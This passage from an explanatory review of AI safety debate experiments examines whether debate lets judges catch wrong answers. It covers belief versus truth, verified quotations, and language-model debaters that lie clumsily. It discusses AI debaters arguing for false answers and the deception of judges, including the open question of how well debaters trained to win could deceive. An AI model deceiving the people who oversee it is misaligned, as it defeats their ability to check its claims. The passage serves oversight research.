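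In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes. The judges also began to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show whether either alone would have prevented a gain. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

The critic's first statement produced all of the improvement. In the pairs where debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases when Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three.

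In these experiments, the judge read the whole exchange and decided which answer seemed right, as Khan and colleagues point out about their own design. The experiments therefore did not test the narrowing that settles the prime-counting debate, and a high win rate is not evidence that narrowing a dispute works in practice. The physics debates between people did split claims into smaller ones, but they ran into obfuscated arguments.

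### Whether truth or belief gives the advantage

Debaters assigned the true answer in an experiment usually have another advantage, because they would have chosen that answer anyway. In Kenton and colleagues' tests, the debating model picked the right answer on its own for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

Belief alone could produce a high win rate. Suppose a debater wins 80% of the time when defending what it believes against an opponent who shares that belief, and truth makes no difference. If both debaters believe the right answer on 84% of questions, the true side will win:

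0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 20% = 70%

The true side appears to have an overall advantage of about 150 Elo points, but it wins only one debate in five on questions where the debaters are mistaken.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated belief from truth by using questions without an established right answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four language models each question several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated each other in both roles, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. The debaters were more persuasive when defending positions they already held.

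Nevertheless, when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the one that went against the model's belief, particularly for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical. One possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs and favoured positions it agreed with even when the arguments for them were worse. Language models often learn from similar material, and some of the dilemmas were fairly one-sided. Carro and colleagues accept that the judge's beliefs may have affected its verdicts.

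Kenton and colleagues' data partly test whether a debater's belief matters, using questions with known answers. They sorted debates by which answer the debating model had chosen for itself. When that choice was wrong, the true side was defending an answer the model had rejected. Judges were less accurate in these debates, as one would expect if belief matters, but the model had also found these questions hardest, which could explain the drop by itself. Having an opponent still made a large difference, since judges caught the wrong choice much more often in debate than when a single adviser argued for it.

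An advantage that comes from belief may be enough for debate to expose an AI system that knows the right answer and lies, because its opponent will be defending the answer they both believe. But if the system is sincerely mistaken and its opponent is a copy of it, the same advantage favors the wrong answer. People arguing without an opponent also defended a wrong answer much better when they believed it. Future experiments could separate the effect of belief from the effect of truth by choosing questions that debaters often get wrong and reporting the true side's win rate on those questions separately.

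### What verified quotations contribute

The largest measured benefits of debate come from text experiments where software confirmed that quotations were real. Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates with quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Free argument therefore helped the false side, which could use it to explain away an awkward passage or describe events that never happened.

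Khan and colleagues consider this dependence on verified quotations a limitation. They expect useful debates to rest on evidence that the judge can verify, like the genuine certificates in the economists' models. Parrish and colleagues' result fits this expectation, since their readers benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

Even when debaters could quote the story, debate only partly made up for the judge's inability to read it. In Khan and colleagues' tests, language-model judges were right 92.5% of the time when they could read the story, compared with 76% after a debate. The judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software had not verified, despite instructions not to.

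Debate can help even when no text is hidden from the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the judge could see the whole problem, but a critic could name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through it. Like a verified quotation, such an input gives the judge something to check. It is much harder to provide something similar for a claim that rests on experience, or on knowledge a model picked up in training and cannot trace to a source.

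### Debaters that are bad at lying

Developers train most language models to be honest, which may handicap the false side. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 87% of sessions when GPT-4 advised them to choose a wrong answer, but in only 74% when it recommended the right one. Apparently GPT-4 lied too clumsily to fool most judges, and some still doubted it when it was honest. Human advisers were much better at misleading judges, and succeeded in 40% of the sessions where they argued for a wrong answer.

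Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They adjusted the instructions and used the most plausible wrong answer to each question, which reduced the problem. They still doubt whether their results would hold for deceptive models. Kenton and colleagues propose repeating their experiments with models without honesty training.

If the true side won more often only because its opponents lied badly, its advantage should disappear against skilled liars. The debates between people are some evidence that it doesn't, because experienced debaters defended the false answers and the true side still won 84% of the time. The win rate with GPT-4 was lower, at 78%, though the difference could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues' trend is also evidence that the advantage doesn't disappear, because selecting for persuasiveness increased the true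 side's advantage in debate.

Neither result shows what a debater would do after long training to win. Students who debate part-time have had little chance to find the most effective deceptions, and picking the best of 16 arguments is a weak substitute for training on thousands of verdicts. In all the language-model experiments described here, researchers measured accuracy without first training the debaters against the judge. Kenton and colleagues stress that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have finished such training.

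### Questions without decisive evidence

Most of these experiments used questions that a few passages, a calculation or a failed test could settle. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences, but their debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, so a handful of passages was usually enough. The dispute over the letter is different because it involves a hundred small details.

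Irving and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty in 2018. They normally want a debater to lose if the opponent finds a flaw in any of its points, but this would be unfair to a case built from many weak points. They suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if it was overstated. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that this version of debate would need experiments. None of the experiments described here includes such a rule.

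Questions that depend on judgment are also hard to use in an experiment, because researchers can count the true side's wins only if they know which side is true. The COVID-19 study covered a contested subject but used only claims with a factual answer. Carro and colleagues used moral questions, so they could measure which side won but not whether that side was right.

Forecasts can avoid this problem because people must weigh many uncertain signs to make them, and the right answer later becomes known. The quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a persuader included forecasts, but each quiz taker heard from only one side.
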